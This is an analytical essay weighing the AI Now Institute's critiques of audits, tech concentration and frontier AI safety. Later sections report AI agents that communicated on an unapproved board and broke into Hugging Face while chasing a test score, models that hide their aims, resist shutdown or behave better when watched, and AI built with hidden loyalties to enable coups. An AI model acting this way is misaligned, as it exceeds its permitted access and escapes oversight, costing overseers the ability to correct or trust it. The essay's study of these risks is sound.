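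The Washington law is an example of what the AI Now Institute dislikes about audits. In its chapter on audits, the institute distinguishes those a company does itself, those it pays a contractor to do, and those done by outsiders, such as journalists, who have no contract with it. There is no agreement on what any of them should test. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", and that wording lets an auditor choose the risks that least threaten the company. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse to fit any template.

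The institute prefers inspections like the one Australia's competition regulator carried out on the algorithms of the travel site Trivago. The regulator knew which legal standard it was applying, and in cases like this officials can usually consider the code alongside other evidence, such as executives' testimony.

Audits by outsiders also shift work from the company to the outsiders, who have to discover that a system exists, get hold of data, pay for the analysis and persuade somebody to act. The company can wait, or it can shut them out, as Facebook did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertisements. Inviting affected communities to take part can make this worse, because people harmed by a system must then give up their time to fix it. Whittaker also has doubts about AI auditing as a field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022),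 by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, quotes her calling it "sort of an aspirational category".

The AI Now Institute wants legal protection for independent researchers and calls outside audits "pivotal" in galvanising campaigns, but it fears that audits will displace bans. As evidence, it cites companies' enthusiasm for audits and a US Chamber of Commerce official who told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive rules were premature. This is good evidence that industry prefers audits to bans, but it doesn't show that legislators would have passed bans, rather than nothing, if audits had not been on offer.

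In 2025 the AI Now Institute still put bright-line rules first. It wanted governments to ban emotion detection, the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims. It also proposed barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. But it wanted to require independent testing too, and to make companies hand over the necessary information. This seems reasonable, because legal access would remove much of the burden the institute had complained of.

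Voluntary audits are still open to the original criticism. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor hired by the company is in the middle category and has an incentive to keep its client satisfied.

### What outside tests of face analysis achieved

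The best evidence for audits comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service, were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time and about darker-skinned women 20.8% to 34.7% of the time.

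Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and the small American company Kairos, neither of which the first study had named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
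| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first study had all improved a lot, and all did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not tested. This was not a controlled experiment. Without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether they had been improving too, and the named companies knew what kind of test to prepare for. Still, publication very likely made some difference.

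The case also supports the institute's complaint about burdens, since Microsoft and IBM could have run such a test themselves before selling the software. But the audit also helped campaigners against police use of face analysis, who cited its figures. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but audits and demands for a ban reinforced each other in this case, the opposite of what the institute feared.

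The table also fits poorly with the theory about concentration. Microsoft and Amazon, both Big Tech companies, had the best and worst results in the follow-up, and Kairos, a much smaller company, was in between. Five companies are too few to establish a general rule, but in this test a company's size mattered less than whether the earlier audit had exposed its errors.

### Whether concentration causes the bias

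Kak and Myers West say that AI is "exacerbating patterns of inequality" in housing, and cite a study of mortgages, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace. The study relies on the fact that the government-sponsored firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the risk of default for many American mortgages. They charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers fall in the same band on both measures, the lender has no reason based on credit risk to charge one of them more.

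Lenders did charge black and Latino borrowers more. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the cost at over $450 million a year, including on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the racial gap was about the same at online lenders that rely on algorithms as at other lenders. On the government-insured loans, it was smaller at the online lenders. People often quote a 2019 draft, in which the online lenders' gap was 40% smaller, but the published result is less favorable to algorithms. The study therefore shows inequality in algorithmic lending, but not that algorithms made it worse.

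It is even weaker evidence about Big Tech, because these were mortgage lenders and not cloud companies. The 2019 draft suggested that lenders might be charging more where they faced little competition, or charging more to borrowers who were unlikely to shop around. If so, lenders' market power contributes to discrimination, but breaking up Amazon would not reduce that power.

Small vendors and public agencies can also produce biased systems. Northpointe was not a large company when it made COMPAS, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used health programs like the one that favoured white patients. AI Now itself addressed its first recommendation in 2017 to public agencies. Concentration among five technology companies can't explain the bias in these systems.

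AI Now's Kak and Myers West argue that Big Tech's business methods push other companies to follow, as when Google and Facebook made surveillance-based advertising the normal way to earn money online. Brennan and colleagues add that different vendors sell the older and newer systems, but that the incentives and failures are much the same. A court or an employer buys the software, and the people it is used to judge have no part in the sale, so the vendor has little reason to care how it affects them.

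A reader might reasonably find the second part of this answer more convincing than the first, but it attributes bias to vendors' incentives rather than to concentration. If every vendor has the same incentive, bias would survive a break-up of the largest ones. Fifty small companies competing to sell cheap hiring software might even test it less for bias, because testing costs money and the applicants aren't paying.

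Concentration is better at explaining how far a bias spreads. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects a certain applicant one time in five, and she applies to ten employers. If they use ten unrelated programs whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. The average error rate is the same, but sharing a model makes it far more likely that an applicant is wrongly rejected by every employer. Kak and Myers West come close to this point when they call the big companies a "single point of failure", though their example is a 2017 outage at Amazon's cloud service that disrupted hospitals. A shared model is also quicker to repair, because one correction can reach every customer.

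Concentration can also explain why some biases last. A company with money and political access can more easily get a proposed ban replaced with a weaker law, as campaigners believe Microsoft did in Washington state. Biases with different causes should have different remedies. Separating cloud companies from model developers would reduce that political influence and might give employers more models to choose from, but it would do nothing about a vendor like Northpointe. A ban on emotion detection, or a duty to prove that a product works fairly before selling it, would apply equally to small and large vendors, and the case for either does not depend on concentration being the cause of bias.

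## AI Now's criticism of frontier safety, and the replies

Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity work for the companies that the AI Now Institute considers too powerful. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies and governments to cooperate to "pace" the frontier and let in more outside observers, as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

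AI Now's staff spent much of the autumn arguing that extinction was the wrong thing to warn about. They and their allies make four complaints, which people often treat as one: that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harm, that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them, that talk of "artificial general intelligence" shuts down scrutiny, and that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with something weaker. One can accept the last complaint and reject the other three.

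### The case for worrying about loss of control

In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, experts and public figures call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human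 extinction warning* (2026).

These researchers argue that developers don't write a model's aims into it, but reward behaviour they like and have no reliable way to check which aims the training produced. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to hide them and to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue any aim once it is off. People can catch and correct the problem while such systems are weak, but they might not get a second attempt with a system that outmatched its overseers. The researchers therefore want a solution before any disaster has happened. They differ most from AI Now on this last point, because AI Now usually studies harm that has already been documented.

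The probabilities deserve less trust than the reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the danger at 10% to 20%, but says that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". The other estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) go as high as 99.99%. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. So the dispute is about future systems and how much we can learn about them from today's.

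### Whether the warnings distract

Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and AI Now's staff were still making the complaint ten years later. Kate Brennan took part in a New York Times discussion of AI rules on 26 October 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she pushed the conversation away from "abstract risk" and towards harms that companies are already causing. Brian Merchant, the institute's journalist in residence, had just published *The big tech defectors you're not hearing about*. The title presumably contrasts these defectors with Coxon, who was better known.

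Merchant was writing about the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held in New York on 19 October. The crowd cheered Lina Khan, whom Kak and Myers West had advised at the Federal Trade Commission, and heard the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised to press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill that would expand the state's moratorium on data centres and write it into law, as Yildirim reported in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul had already imposed the moratorium, the first in any American state, by executive order.

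The best test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans beforehand. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

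The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. If attention worked as the op-ed assumed, concern about bias should have dropped among people who read those headlines. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

That is strong evidence about public opinion, but Crawford was also writing about money and conferences. A person can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a legislature has only so many days in session. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

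Government policy provides examples on both sides. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which AI Now had wanted since 2019. It also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", so legislators were evidently able to address both concerns. But in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This looks like the loss Crawford feared, though ministers justified the change by citing weapons, cyber-attacks and crime rather than extinction.

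Coverage of extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out other subjects in the autumn of 2026. The AI Now Institute lists eighteen press mentions between 8 October and 10 November, on subjects from nurses' working conditions to the climate. We can't know how many it would have had in a quieter autumn, but reporters writing about extinction also wanted a critic to quote, and they called AI Now.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

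Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which AI Now carries on its website, argues that frightening claims about AI could help the firms that make them. If AI is portrayed as an all-powerful machine, every country wants to have it first, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. This portrayal also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

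The blogger Scott Alexander replied to a cruder version of this argument, in which the companies invented the danger to boost their shares or get their competitors banned. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. People who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer, but corporate marketing can't easily explain such a majority. Coxon and others also gave up a lot of money to speak out. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology.

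Alexander is clearly right about motive, but the editorial's argument doesn't depend on it. A sincere warning can still attract investors, and a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the rules that suit it. One of Alexander's own stories shows how this happens. It involves Amodei, who was sincere and now runs one of the firms in the AI race. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser at OpenAI, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

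The evidence that these warnings lead to rules favouring incumbents is mixed. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to license developers of powerful models, which would have burdened OpenAI less than a start-up. But the next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. Safety groups supported it, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that wanted safety rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to support the bill, unless they expected a weaker one.

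In September 2026 six companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact lets the developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had been asking for and found varied proposals without clear rules. When OpenAI's head of global affairs published an essay on policy in November, Brennan dismissed it as a private company promoting policies for its own benefit.

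The rules so far favour the companies, even though the companies didn't make up the danger to get such rules. Safety researchers have as much reason as AI Now to mind this, because if Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, it is a terrible idea to let developers decide how closely anyone watches them.

### "AGI" as an answer to everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the first chapter of *Artificial Power*, Brennan and her colleagues call it a mythology and say it serves as the argument to end all other arguments. If someone objects that data centres use too much electricity, for example, the answer is that AGI will fix the climate. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made almost exactly this argument in 2024, saying that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather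 bet on AI solving the problem than constrain the technology.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" helps those who promise it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Without an agreed test or a deadline, no one can show that the promise has failed, so a politician who accepts it never has clear grounds to ask for the money back.

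This is a good argument against Schmidt, but a poor one against Coxon or Christiano, who use the same forecast to demand more scrutiny. One version of their position does silence people, namely that AGI is so dangerous that the responsible company has to build it before the irresponsible one does. Anthropic has long defended its existence on grounds like these, and the complaint is fair there. Coxon quit over something very similar.

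Brennan and her colleagues also doubted that the technology was close to what its makers promised, but results over the following eighteen months counted against this doubt. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In September about 10,000 of the company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Mathematicians and a rival team dispute the credit for the method, but not that AI did work people had failed to do for generations.

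None of this shows that a hospital's software treats patients fairly, and AI Now mostly documents failures of that kind. A system can prove theorems and still predict the wrong thing about a patient. But the institute can no longer dismiss forecasts of great capability as salesmanship, and in a way it shouldn't want to. Who owns the products matters more the better they work, whereas if they didn't work, the companies' power would rest on a bubble and might end with it.

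### Older standards of safety

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes the most technical of the four complaints about frontier safety. Her work as a safety engineer requires her to take catastrophe seriously. She has worked on nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people, and she helped OpenAI assess the hazards of Codex, its early program for writing code.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written at the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argued that AI developers confuse safety with alignment. In engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. An aligned system, one that does what its designers intend, can still be unsafe because designers can intend something harmful. She proposed assessing an AI system for a defined set of conditions, as engineers assess a driverless car only for certain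 roads, speeds and weather.

Khlaaf and Myers West applied this to the armed forces in April 2025, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write that after the nuclear programmes of the Cold War, societies settled on how much risk they would tolerate from dangerous technology, and regulators hold weapons and power stations to those limits. Nobody has agreed such limits for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own, influenced by a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", because the companies keep the word "safety" but replace the methods. They fear that the armed forces will then adopt commercial models that could not pass the tests required of any other military system.

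*Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier paper by the two of them and Whittaker, gives an example. Debate about military misuse had focused on whether a model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. But armed forces were already using AI to select targets, and commercial models trained on personal data could help an adversary do so too. Safety tests for whether a model can help build such weapons would not detect these uses.

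A little arithmetic shows how far apart the standards are. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year:

$$1-(1-0.1)^{1/10}\approx 0.0105$$

That is about a hundred times the limit, and the risk is to everyone on Earth. Khlaaf would probably object, rightly, that Hubinger's figure isn't a measured failure rate. But a nuclear regulator wouldn't license a plant if its engineer had no measured failure rate, only a gut feeling of 10%. Her standards and his fears both imply that the company should not be building its AI systems.

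Frontier-safety researchers reply that the older methods assume a component that isn't trying to pass the test. A model, unlike a valve, may behave better when it can recognise that it is being tested, and a thousand hours of such testing could then be poor evidence of how it will behave in the next hour. A general-purpose model also doesn't come with a list of the conditions it is meant for. Some of these researchers have nevertheless borrowed the "safety case" from nuclear power and aviation, where the operator must make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. This is quite close to what Khlaaf wants, though it would be closer if a regulator, rather than the developer, decided whether the argument was good enough.

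In WIRED on 10 November 2026, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from what the AI Now Institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and pointed to the rigorous methods of the existing field of risk assessment. "Unsubstantiated" is fair if it means that nobody has demonstrated the risk as one would for a reactor, but less fair as a claim that there is no evidence at all, because by then a large incident had occurred that could be debated as evidence.

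### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

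Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, told the New York Times that the companies were responsible for failing to apply standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the institute's summary of the 26 October article. The institute had some standing to say so, because on 8 July it had published *Double Agents*, a paper on the cyber risks of using AI agents for defence (AI Now Institute, *Research* page). California made a similar charge when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

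In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport adds that the summer's hacking agents were a special case. They had hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, and few or no limits on what they could do. Ordinary coding agents have caused nothing comparable. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of their work and found no high-severity incident.

All this is probably true, and it suggests that a programmer's assistant isn't about to run amok. But weak security explains only how the agents got out, not why 700 of them did so together. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued the score, which was only a proxy for it, and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. That is plain misalignment, on a scale that people could still contain. Explaining the incident requires both weak security and misalignment, just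 as explaining the health program's bias requires both a wrong target and an unequal society.

The break-in also shows a problem with assessing AI by its approved use. Nobody had sold these agents, so a regulator who looked only at finished products would have acted too late. An AI developer is better compared to a laboratory that handles dangerous germs, which has to meet containment rules during research. Safety engineering can help a lot here, and Milanov's complaint is a start.

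People lost control of a test in the incident, but they stopped the agents and investigated them afterwards. Permanent loss of human control over the world is still a forecast, and the incident doesn't show that a future system could cause it.

### Power as a safety problem

The claim that frontier safety leaves the power of companies in place fits the voluntary pact much better than it fits the research. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The leader of a company or a state might make the systems loyal to himself, a developer might build in a hidden loyalty, or a small group might keep the strongest systems for its own use. Alignment would not protect against any of these. *AI-Enabled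 Coups* recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power to AI without a coup or a scheming machine. In their view, governments and companies treat people tolerably partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, that need weakens, and each company or state that goes along with this gains an advantage over those that don't. People could lose their influence over the economy first and then over the state, which would have less reason to protect them. Much of this resembles what Kak and Myers West argue, except for the prediction that the companies' owners might eventually lose control as well.

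Some campaigners have begun to join the two causes. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), a manager of Mamdani's mayoral campaign who now advises an AI safety group, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also cut the companies' profits, so safety advocates should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to help them. On this view, a law against using algorithms to deny people health benefits belongs to the same campaign as a pause on frontier models. The slogans have also become similar. Coxon accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, and the AI Now Institute used nearly the same words to describe what Brennan had said in the New York Times.

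The two sides will still find it hard to agree about competition. People who fear loss of control think more companies mean a faster race, in which each has less time for safety. Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier is an attempt to slow that race, but a few dominant firms agreeing on how fast to go looks like a cartel to people who fear concentrated power. A public limit that bound every developer would meet both objections, but most of the people who know enough to set it work for the companies.
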